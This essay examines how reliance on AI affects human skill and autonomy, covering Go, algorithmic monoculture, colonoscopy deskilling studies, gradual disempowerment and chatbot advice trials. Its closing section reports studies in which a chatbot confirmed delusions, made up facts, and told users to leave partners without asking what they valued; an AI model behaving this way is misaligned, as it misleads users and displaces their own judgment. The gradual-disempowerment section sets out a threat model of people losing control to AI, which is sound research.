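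Chess players often describe choosing such moves, but anecdotes are much easier to find than counts of how often this works. A Go match in July 2026 illustrates the principle fairly well. Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against the program KataGo with a two-stone handicap in his favour, worth about 18 points. Lantz discusses the match with the Go teacher Nate Morse in *go lives*. In the first game, KataGo's opening was so strange that Shin thought it was trying to exploit him instead of playing the best moves. He played too cautiously, then too aggressively, and lost. In the second, he steered into a long, complicated corner pattern he had learned from KataGo's own analysis. The pattern used up a large part of the board, which left KataGo less room to catch up, and Shin won that game and the next.

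So a surprise can unsettle even the best player in the world, and memorised machine lines help whoever knows them. One match with a handicap doesn't prove much more than that. But in general, the more players memorise the same lines, the more a player gains from an unfamiliar one, which should somewhat limit how alike their play becomes. This incentive didn't stop the rise that Choi and colleagues measured, though even after that rise most corners did not follow one of the top four patterns.

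### Scientists' output and the range of their topics

Scientists also have a reason to avoid doing what everyone else does, since credit goes to whoever is first. But they have reasons to join a busy field, which has more data, more readers and more people to cite a paper.

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied 41.3 million natural science papers for *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which Nature accepted for publication. They used a language model to identify papers whose authors had worked with AI methods. Scientists who used AI in their research published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became research project leaders 1.37 years earlier. AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% contraction in the range of topics that scientists studied collectively and 22% less engagement between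 scientists. To explain this, Hao and colleagues propose that AI-assisted work moves towards the areas with the most data, where it automates established fields more than it opens new ones.

The scientists decided for themselves whether to use AI, so AI may not explain all the differences between users and non-users. Well-funded and ambitious researchers probably take up new tools sooner, and they would have published more than others even without AI. A threefold difference in output is so large that some of it almost certainly comes from who adopts AI. Topics may also affect adoption. Someone who works on protein structures has plenty of data and good reason to use machine learning, while someone who studies a rare beetle may have neither. If data-rich fields were growing anyway, AI use and the narrowing of topics would rise together even if AI had no effect on what anyone chose to study.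 Settling the question would require giving the tools to some laboratories at random and following their topics for years.

The narrowing is also small compared with the individual gains. If scientists cover 95% of their field's old range with several times the effort, they might well learn more in total. Whether they do depends on what was in the missing 5%, which is hard to know because nobody studied those topics.

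### How everyone can gain while the group loses

A small calculation shows how both findings can be true. Three people are each looking for the one good option among several. Judging independently, each finds it 70% of the time. All three miss it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, so at least one of them finds it in 97.3% of cases. If they all follow a system that is right 80% of the time, each does better than before. But they are all wrong whenever the system is, so at least one of them finds the good option in only 80% of cases.

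Mixed arrangements lie mostly in between. These figures assume that people's mistakes are unrelated to the system's:

| Who follows the system | Average number of people who are right | Chance that at least one is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.1 | 97.3% |
| One person | 2.2 | 98.2% |
| Two people | 2.3 | 94% |
| All three | 2.4 | 80% |

The relevant column depends on the kind of decision. When three doctors prescribe for three patients, one correct dose does nothing for the other two, so the average matters and all three doctors should follow the system. When three laboratories look for a treatment, one success is enough, because the others can check it and copy it. The group does best when one laboratory follows the system and two work independently. If the three had to settle on a single answer by majority vote, independence would help much less. They would be right 78.4% of the time,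 slightly less often than the system alone.

For step 4 of the argument about error, this means that the same system, with the same accuracy, can clearly benefit a clinic and harm a research field. It also explains why people's own choices don't lead to the best arrangement. If two of the three already follow the system, the one who still decides independently can raise her own chance of being right from 70% to 80% by joining them, but the group's chance drops from 94% to 80%. Like the driver who tests an unknown road, she helps the others by staying independent but is more likely to be wrong herself.

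However, the calculation overstates how well people do as a group because it treats their mistakes as unrelated. People who learned from the same teachers and textbooks tend to be wrong about the same things, like the London commuters who all trusted one distorted map. If their errors overlapped completely, three people would find the good option no more often than one, and they would lose nothing by all using the same, better system.

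### Algorithmic monoculture

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing a more accurate system can make even the average worse when people compete for the same options, although the table suggests that sharing improves the average.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm either ranks the candidates itself or buys a list from a shared, more accurate algorithm. If both buy, they get the same list. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest candidate on its list who is still available. The theorem holds under two conditions. When two equally accurate lists disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either must be better on average than the second candidate on that list. The firm that hires second must also do better when its rival used a less accurate list, because good candidates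 are then more likely to be left. Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will choose whatever its rival does, although both would do better if neither used it.

In an invented example that uses one of the standard models of ranking errors they studied, three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to a firm. The firms' own lists put the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm does so 59.8% of the time.

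- If both firms use their own lists, each expects a hire worth 6.21.
- If only one buys the algorithm's list, it expects 6.38 and its rival expects less than before.
- If both buy it, each expects 6.18. A firm that went back to its own list at that point would get 6.14.

Each firm therefore buys the list, and both end up slightly worse off. The loss falls on whichever firm hires second. If the firms used separate lists, the second would assess the remaining candidates independently and often find a good one whom the first had overlooked. Instead, it hires the runner-up from the same ranking, including any errors that ranking contains. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

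In this example the harm occurs only if the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range the firms would not both buy it, and above it they both gain. An algorithm that was right 72% of the time would raise the expected hire to 6.64. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are mostly small too, at about 4% in one with three candidates and 0.551 against 0.552 in another with three firms. They can construct far worse cases by letting a bad hire cost a firm more than it earns, but sharing an algorithm does no harm under some patterns of error and helps under others. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk".

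So the theorem becomes a weaker general warning about accuracy as systems improve. It also doesn't cover everything people fear from a shared algorithm. A flaw in the algorithm would affect every employer at once, and an applicant it underrates may be rejected by all of them, however good the average hire is.

### Models of knowledge collapse

Kleinberg and Raghavan treat people's knowledge as fixed. Economists have since asked what happens if people also stop learning. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) assume that a good decision needs two kinds of knowledge. *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a summary from the Stone Center, the MIT centre that published the paper, gives the example of an investor, who needs general knowledge, such as how shares differ from bonds, and knowledge of her own case, such as her other income and how much risk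 she can tolerate. Each kind is worth more in combination with the other.

The model's main assumption is that people acquire both kinds of knowledge through the same effort. When the investor studies her own position, she also learns a little about markets in general, and some of that reaches other people through conversation or her writing. She does all the work of studying but gets only part of the benefit, so people study too little even without AI. The AI system in the model gives her good advice on her own case but adds nothing to the knowledge people share.

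Suppose her chance of making a good decision is general knowledge multiplied by knowledge of her own case, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If general knowledge is 0.9 and knowledge of her own case is 0.6, her chance is 0.54. The AI raises knowledge of her own case to 0.9 and her chance to 0.81, so she stops studying. This is sensible, because her studying added very little to general knowledge. But if everyone stops studying and general knowledge falls to 0.5, her chance falls to 0.45, lower than before she had the AI.

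In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, general knowledge can eventually vanish if people cut their effort sharply when advice improves and the advice is accurate enough. People's welfare need not keep rising with the accuracy of the advice, and the best level is somewhere short of perfect. From this the Stone Center derives a policy of a temporary moratorium on AI agents to let public knowledge recover, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. Such a cap would mean knowingly giving people worse advice, and the case for it depends on the model being right. Better ways of pooling what people learn would be a gentler remedy, since they always raise welfare in the model.

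Several of the model's assumptions are open to challenge. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that summaries often omit the condition about effort, which must hold for the collapse to occur. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model consists of identical cohorts that never overlap. Real societies contain grandmothers, who learned things before the new tool came and can still teach them, and Robbins argues that including them would change the results on stability.

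Go does not fit the assumption that machines add nothing to general knowledge. The later Go programs learned by playing against themselves, so they would have been just as strong without new ideas from professionals. Players learned from what the programs discovered, and those discoveries became general knowledge. The model fits better where a system draws mostly on what people have written and leads them to write less.

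Newer models change the set-up without removing the risk. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (November 2026) describes one by Baumann and colleagues in which people choose between making an effort and using a generative model whose benefit declines the more they use it. Welfare in that model can fall below its level before AI. Collins and colleagues simulated a population that learns partly from an AI system, which in turn follows the population's average. They built on Rogers' paradox, an older result in which copiers multiply, because copying takes less effort than finding things out, until too few people are checking whether the world has changed. The population then ends up no better off on average than if nobody had copied. All of these models are theoretical, and only observation can show how much effort people really give up, which is the quantity that matters most in the economists'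 version.

### Systems that vary their advice

Uniform advice is arguably a design choice. If three people used three different systems, each right 80% of the time and with unrelated errors, at least one person would find the good option in 99.2% of cases, more often than with a shared system or unaided judgment. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and two colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory, using a model of systems that pool people's beliefs and feed the result back to them. Local systems, trained on data from one community or topic, improved learning in every environment considered, while replacing them with a single global system made learning worse on at least one question.

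For *Diversifying AI* (2023), researchers trained a group of players based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, and rewarded them for playing differently from each other. In popular opening positions, the players chose different moves, all of which grandmasters use at the highest level. The group also solved twice as many hard chess puzzles as ordinary AlphaZero. Across 3,233 openings, the players chose an average of 2.45 different moves per position when each ran 400 simulations before moving, and 1.65 when each ran 100,000, so some of the variety apparently disappeared when they searched longer.

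That experiment involved no people, so it didn't test whether users would accept the varied advice. When several options are almost equally good, as in many chess openings, a user loses almost nothing if the system gives her a different one from her neighbour's. When her option is clearly worse, the system is using her to explore for others, and she has the same claim to be told as a driver on an untested road. Commercial systems that learn from largely the same data may also make many of the same mistakes, so using several of them may not provide independent opinions.

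People may also reduce variety themselves by sharing their opinions. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised a particular eighth move in a well-known opening. The move had been growing in popularity, and those who played it won a respectable share of their games. Beheim recounts that professionals dropped it shortly afterwards, twenty years before they could have used a program to check whether Go Seigen was right.

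## Doctors who lose unaided skill, and how reliance becomes hard to reverse

Professional Go players study with AI programs but play their tournament games alone, so they keep practising without help. Many doctors now work with AI. If they lose their unaided skill as a result, they can no longer tell when the AI is wrong and can only guess when to disagree with it. Step 2 of the argument about error is the claim that people lose both the occasions to choose otherwise and the ability to do so. These doctors would have lost the ability, which is the more serious loss.

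Researchers have tested this most directly in colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist passes a camera through the patient's bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software draws a box around anything in the camera's video that looks like an adenoma. The usual measure of an endoscopist's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which he or she finds at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to die of bowel cancer later.

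### A fall in detection at four Polish centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced detection software at the end of 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the software on or off according to the date, so the endoscopists still did many colonoscopies without it. The study compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after. The same 19 endoscopists did all of them, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the drop is quite uncertain.

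The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but the centres also became busier that winter. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its national screening programme, which let them take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, against 795 in the first. The new patients may have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture, and the reason for referral is unknown for more than a third of the patients in the comparison. Busier endoscopists may also have spent less time looking, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on inspection times. The two centres with the highest rates beforehand fell the most, as would be expected if their autumn rates had been high by chance. Ruling out these explanations would require a comparison with similar centres that had no AI.

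The change was also oddly fast. After a settling-in period, each endoscopist did an average of only about 39 colonoscopies with AI during the study. It would be surprising if people with an average of 28 years' experience forgot what an adenoma looks like after so few. It is more likely that they looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors used to decision support become less motivated and focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when AI was on. A lapse of attention is just as bad for the patient, but it should be easier to correct than a lost skill.

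In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed a kinder interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and attend to others, such as exposing the whole bowel wall or telling dangerous growths from harmless ones. Van de Sande and colleagues think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. The idea is reasonable, but the Polish data don't show whether the endoscopists improved at anything else. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating.

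### What later studies found

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after their use of AI. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers recorded how often each endoscopist found a polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of at least 5 millimetres. The experienced group's rate went from 28.3% before AI to 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The less experienced group's rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3%. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before.

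The Norwegian and Polish results could both be right. By the last phase the Norwegians had stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Poles were still using it on other days, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary. The Norwegian study also excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. In Poland the number of advanced adenomas, the large or most abnormal ones, did not fall, so the endoscopists there were apparently missing smaller, less abnormal growths, and a similar loss in Norway might not have shown up. Three of the less experienced Norwegians also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, too few to reveal a modest change.

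A Japanese study had a set-up closer to the Polish study's. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at a centre with AI in half of its examination units. In the units without AI, detection did not decline over three years, and endoscopists who had been good at the start kept improving. But gains from ordinary experience over so long a period could hide a loss of unaided skill.

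*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, looked for direct evidence that clinicians perform worse unaided after using AI, and found only the Polish study. For now, the claim that AI deskills doctors rests largely on data from four centres over one winter.

### The gain while the AI is on

There is much more evidence for a gain while the AI is switched on. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, a meta-analysis from March 2026, pooled 48 randomised trials with 38,986 patients. With the system used in Poland, endoscopists were 26% more likely to find an adenoma, which would raise a rate of 28% to about 35%. But *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, a German trial of 914 patients, found rates of 34.5% with AI and 32.9% without, a difference that could easily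 be chance.

Trials like these may also overstate the AI's benefit. If endoscopists who are used to AI do worse without it, the comparison group's detection rate is too low and the AI seems to add more than it does. After the Polish centres introduced AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with it and 22.4% without it, but even the higher rate was no better than the 28.4% they had before AI.

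Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, largely avoided this problem by comparing hospitals. The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) supplied devices to 42 randomly selected facilities, and 97 others served as controls. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the equipped facilities and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the controls, a difference in change of nearly 5 percentage points. The figures for equipped facilities include colonoscopies done with the device off, so they already reflect any harm from weaker unaided skill. They don't measure how the same endoscopists would do if they lost the devices, and Dominitz and colleagues call the risk of deskilling undetermined.

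*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, reports that many of the extra finds are tiny adenomas and that the effect of finding them on cancer and deaths is still unknown. The effect of the Polish loss is equally uncertain, since the detection of advanced adenomas and cancers there did not fall. HMP Global Learning Network reports a more encouraging national study, in which 0.11% of patients developed bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, against 0.21% before it. But this study also compares one period with another, so anyone who discounts the Polish result for that reason has to discount this one too.

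An endoscopist learns nothing from missing an adenoma, because she doesn't know she missed it, and the miss doesn't serve any value that the software doesn't account for. The comparison at step 4, between the errors people avoid and what they lose, therefore favors using AI in colonoscopy.

### The ironies of automation

Long before hospitals used AI, engineers were asking how good automation can weaken the people who work with it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how designers of industrial plants and aircraft cockpits automate whatever they can, often because they consider the human operator unreliable. They leave the operator to do the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, watch the machine, and take over if it fails.

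Taking over requires skills that decline without use. An operator who has only watched for years may overcorrect, as a beginner would, and then be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from her own correction. She is also short of information. Bainbridge describes manual operators who came in up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone called to an emergency has no time for that. Something has usually gone wrong by the time she takes over, so she needs to be better than average even though she is out of practice. Watching the machine doesn't keep her in practice, because people can't concentrate for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens.

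In an invented example, a radiologist reads 100 scans, of which 90 are routine and 10 are difficult. Alone, she gets 95% of the routine scans and 70% of the difficult ones right, for a total of 85.5 + 7 = 92.5. Software then takes over the routine scans and gets 99% of them right, which raises the total to 89.1 + 7 = 96.1. After some years without routine practice, her accuracy on the difficult scans falls to 50%, and the total drops to 94.1. Patients as a group are still better off than before the software, but those with difficult scans are worse off. Her accuracy on the difficult scans would have to fall below 34% before the total dropped below her original 92.5. If the software breaks down, however, she has to read all 100 scans herself, including the routine ones she no longer practices on.

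Colonoscopy only partly fits this pattern. The software doesn't take patients away from the endoscopist, who still steers the camera and sees every image, but she may practise searching less. In a letter printed alongside the one by van de Sande and colleagues, two gastroenterologists worry that endoscopists will begin to look for the AI's markings instead of for polyps. This would do most harm with serrated lesions, precancerous growths that look different from ordinary adenomas and are harder to find. The devices in the VA study did not improve detection of these lesions, although some trials of similar systems suggest a benefit.

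Bainbridge proposed letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, training them on simulators. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly recommend that hospitals schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI off. Simulation seems fairer where it is good enough, because when a doctor practises on real patients with the AI off, those patients bear the burden of keeping her skilled, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

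### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Bainbridge noted that the first automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Deskilling, in the strict sense, is the loss of a skill someone once had, whereas a trainee who has always worked with AI may never develop it.

Never learning the skill is probably a greater danger than losing it. An expert who has stopped searching carefully can start again, and the Norwegian results suggest that she does. Someone who never learned would have to start from scratch, perhaps after the people who could have taught her have retired. A skill that never developed is also harder to notice is missing, because there is no earlier performance to compare with. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, quotes an editorial on the VA study which warned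 that the devices could act as a crutch for trainees and hide their lack of skill until someone removes the devices. The less experienced Norwegians showed no such harm, but each of them had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) provides controlled evidence about learning from a much simpler task. It reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Live Science covered the research in an October 2026 news story, *10 minutes is all it takes*, which said that a short spell of AI help made people quicker to give up. In the first experiment, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. Some had a chatbot that had the solutions and would supply them on request. Then the chatbot disappeared without warning, and everyone tried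 three more problems alone. They could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers. The whole session took about 13 minutes.

That experiment had a flaw. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few of the first 12 problems, but a weak participant with the chatbot could pass that test by copying. For the second experiment they screened everyone beforehand with easy problems that had to be done unaided. The third used reading comprehension. These are the results for the final three problems, after the chatbot had gone:

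| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI help | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with screening test | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gaps in solving are 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42 standard deviations, which is small to moderate. The evidence on persistence is weaker. The difference in skipping could be chance in the second experiment, which was the largest overall and the better designed of the two on fractions. In that experiment, 61% of those with the chatbot said they had mainly used it to get answers, and this group later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about as many as people who had never had AI. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so this comparison isn't randomised, although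 the groups had done about equally well on the screening test.

The AI users' lower scores reflect, at least in part, skill they didn't acquire rather than ability they lost. The people without AI had just practised on 11 or 12 fraction problems, while many of the AI users had practised on few or none. Lack of practice may also explain the skipping, since people tend to skip what they find hard. Liu and colleagues suggest two further explanations. Quick answers may make people expect tasks to take less time, so that working alone feels like more effort, and people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do.

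The test came straight after the help ended, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts even an hour. Skipping an unrewarded fraction problem is also very different from giving up on something that matters. A trial by Bastani and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues cite, provides somewhat stronger evidence for schoolwork. High-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse on their own, and a version designed as a tutor reduced the harm.

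### Which lost skills matter for autonomy

People often lose skills without losing any say over their lives. On one plausible view, deskilling harms a person's autonomy only if she needs the skill to perceive what is at stake, to judge it, or to act by her own values. Spotting adenomas is mostly not such a skill. The endoscopist wants healthy patients, and if software finds more adenomas than she does, she gets more of what she values. Her own judgment matters more when she and a frail 85-year-old man have to decide whether to remove a small growth that may never trouble him. That decision depends on what he fears and what he still hopes to do, and if neither of them can think it through any longer, they will decide by the software's measure by default. Losing persistence would matter much more than losing skill with fractions, because people need persistence for almost anything they care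 about.

The view is hard to apply in advance because people don't always know which skills their judgment depends on. A driver who has forgotten the back streets, for example, can't tell when the satnav's route is silly. People also tend not to realize that their perception has declined, since they don't know what they are failing to notice.

Some people also value a skill for its own sake. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Switching was presumably a mistake by the plant's standards, but if those operators cared about doing skilled work, taking it away reduced their autonomy, however well the plant ran.

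### From reliance to dependence

Lost skill is the most obvious way for reliance to become dependence, and the loss can reinforce itself. If unaided work feels harder after each period of help, as Liu and colleagues suggest, people will ask for help sooner the next time. People can at least partly control this kind of dependence, because practice can undo it.

Institutions can also remove the alternative to working with AI. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that the VA decided, based on its study's results, to buy the devices for all its facilities, which have about 155 endoscopy units and do some 240,000 colonoscopies a year. The decision was sensible on the evidence, but soon no VA hospital will be without the devices to serve as a comparison, so a slow loss of skill will be harder to detect. Endoscopists can still switch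 the devices off, and a quarter of those who answered a survey were worried about relying on them too much. If hospitals shortened appointments on the assumption that the software was always running, doctors would be much closer to dependence because they would no longer have time to search unaided.

Competition can make people dependent on AI even if their skills and the means of working without it are intact. Suppose a solicitor drafts two contracts a day by hand at £300 each and earns £600. Her rivals start to delegate the drafting to AI, produce six a day and cut the price to £120, which earns them £720. If she keeps drafting by hand at the new price, she earns £240. She can still draft contracts as well as ever, but she can't make a living from it, so she delegates too. To go back to drafting by hand, she would need clients who will pay more for it or a rule that binds her rivals too,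 because more practice wouldn't raise her income enough.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply this logic of competition to whole societies. They argue that people could lose control through many small improvements in AI, without the sudden takeover by machines that outwit people described in most accounts of AI catastrophe. As machines become cheaper or better than people at labour, decision-making, art and even companionship, the firms and governments that use them will tend to outcompete those that don't.

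People would then lose influence in two ways. Voting, consumer choice and other explicit means of control would weaken as AI took over more of the work and thinking in the economy, culture and the state. People would also lose an implicit protection they rarely think about, which is that institutions serve human interests partly because they need humans to work, pay taxes and fight. A government funded by taxes on AI companies' profits would have less reason to listen to citizens who contributed little. These losses could reinforce each other, since whoever gains economic power can use it to influence politics and culture. Eventually, people might be unable to reverse the process.

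This could happen even if every system did what its owner asked and every decision to delegate was reasonable on its own, like the solicitor's. It could also happen without deskilling, because competition would push aside even people whose skills were sound. Liu and colleagues present their experiments as cognitive evidence for gradual disempowerment, but fifteen minutes of fraction problems is thin support for a claim about civilisation.

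One of several objections to this argument comes from *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises the assumption, common in such scenarios, that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their power. The objection has some merit. Making chips and running data centres requires reliable electricity, enforceable contracts and international trade, so AI progress might well stall if delegation badly damaged the institutions that provide them. That would halt the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, but the damage to those institutions would also harm people.

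*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay, questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all. It argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an AI that shared their aims could govern better and even increase their effective control over events. This is a serious argument, and it takes the critics' case at step 4 to the largest possible scale. But it depends on whose aims the AI shares, and on whether people could still take the decisions back if the AI turned out to be wrong. The essay also guesses that a catastrophe caused by handing over decisions is ten times less likely than one caused by misaligned AI or by an extreme concentration of power, but nobody has the data to check this.

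The same essay considers whether societies could deal with the problems as they arise, for example by taxing AI profits and sharing out the proceeds, or by spreading the ownership of AI companies so that people without jobs still had an income. A gradual process gives more warning than a sudden one, and voters who are losing work have a strong motive to act while their votes still count. But Kulveit and colleagues worry that the means of responding will weaken too. Income from shares or a state payment, for instance, is secure only as long as courts and governments continue to honour it. The time available to respond depends on how early people notice the loss, and the Polish study shows how hard that can be even when only 19 doctors are involved and the result can be counted.

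## Chatbots as advisers on health, work and relationships

Whether a woman was right to leave her husband or turn down a promotion depends partly on what she wants from life, so nobody can settle it the way a pathologist can settle whether a bowel growth was an adenoma. If she lets a chatbot make such decisions, its values could replace hers, and that would be harder to detect than the loss of a skill.

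*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) cites surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of chatbot users regularly ask for personal advice. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They ran a randomised trial to find out whether people act on the advice and whether it helps them.

### A trial of personal advice

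In July 2025 the researchers recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the UK population. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships and answered questions about that part of their life. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. In eight versions the chatbot gave advice on the chosen topic. These covered every combination of three settings: whether the chatbot's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for specific steps or general advice, and whether the chatbot had the participant's personal details. In the ninth version, the control, participants talked about a hobby.

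Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, whose chatbot had made suggestions about hobbies. Of the three settings, only access to personal details made a reliable difference, raising the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. The effect is small, but the chatbot had only some questionnaire answers to use, whereas one in everyday use may draw on months of earlier conversations.

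The researchers also used an AI model to grade how consequential the advice was, how hard it would be to undo and how long it would take to carry out. People followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users don't adjust their reliance to the stakes, but the data are less clear. They estimated that people followed advice less often as the stakes rose, and the margin of uncertainty only just included no effect. People who described their problem as very severe followed the advice least often, at 62%. People may well become more careful when a lot depends on the decision, though apparently only slightly.

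These rates don't show how far the chatbot changed what people did. Someone whose chatbot suggests talking to her manager about her workload may have already planned to do so. The rates also rely on participants' own reports, and some participants may have misremembered or wanted to please the researchers. However, people were more likely to follow advice they had found surprising. If that pattern is real, chatbots sometimes lead people to options they had not considered, which is the opposite of what step 2 of the argument about error would predict. But a chatbot could still give everybody the same suggestion, even if each user finds it surprising.

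To measure well-being, the researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, sleep, anxiety and related topics into one score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had received personal advice scored slightly lower than those who had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared. Luettgau and colleagues describe this as a temporary reduction in well-being, but talking about hobbies gave people a brief lift, which made it a demanding comparison. People who said they had followed the advice felt better at follow-up than those who had not. The same was true in the hobby group, so the most likely explanation is that people who are ready to make changes both follow advice and become happier.

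The trial therefore provides little evidence that advice from chatbots makes people's lives better or worse. About 6 to 8% of participants got worse on short screening tests for depression or anxiety, with similar rates in every group. The researchers used a filter to replace potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one.

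The trial had no group that faced the same problems and decided without a chatbot, which would have been the most useful comparison for the argument about error. Nobody knows whether such a group would have chosen differently or better.

### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Some people use chatbots more heavily than in a single 20-minute session. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million everyday conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

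On one definition, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. This doesn't depend on how much power she has in general, so a prisoner who sees his position clearly and acts by his own values within it is not situationally disempowered. A chatbot could disempower someone who is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. It could convince her that the forest is scrubland, press her without her noticing to rank the economy above nature, or draft a public comment for her that fails to express what she thinks.

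Transcripts seldom reveal what a person values. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation was of a kind that could have one of these effects. One Claude model screened out conversations with no bearing on the matter, such as most coding help. A stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each form. These are the rates, which Anthropic also published in a summary of the research:

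| Form | What a severe case looks like | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot confirms a delusion or makes up facts | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user systematically leaves questions of right and wrong to the chatbot | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

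Severe cases are rare, but moderate or severe potential for at least one form is far more common than average in conversations about personal topics. It appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about healthcare and wellness, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, the most common topic.

The rates are per conversation, so they don't show how many people are at risk. Suppose each user has 300 conversations a year. If severe reality distortion potential were spread randomly across conversations, about one user in five would encounter it at least once a year. If the same number of severe conversations came from people who had thirty each, fewer than one user in a hundred would be affected, but those few would be in real difficulty. Anthropic reports that the patterns mostly involve people who repeatedly seek guidance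 on emotionally charged decisions, which points towards the second case. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately and couldn't track users across conversations.

Users usually took an active part in these exchanges. They asked what to do, whether they were in the wrong and what to write, and they mostly accepted the answers. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote word-for-word messages for people who were dating, including emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending. In another, it labelled users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them, without first asking what the users valued in a relationship. A few people seemed unable to function without Claude, and one asked whether to shower or eat first. About 1 in 2,500 conversations showed severe reliance.

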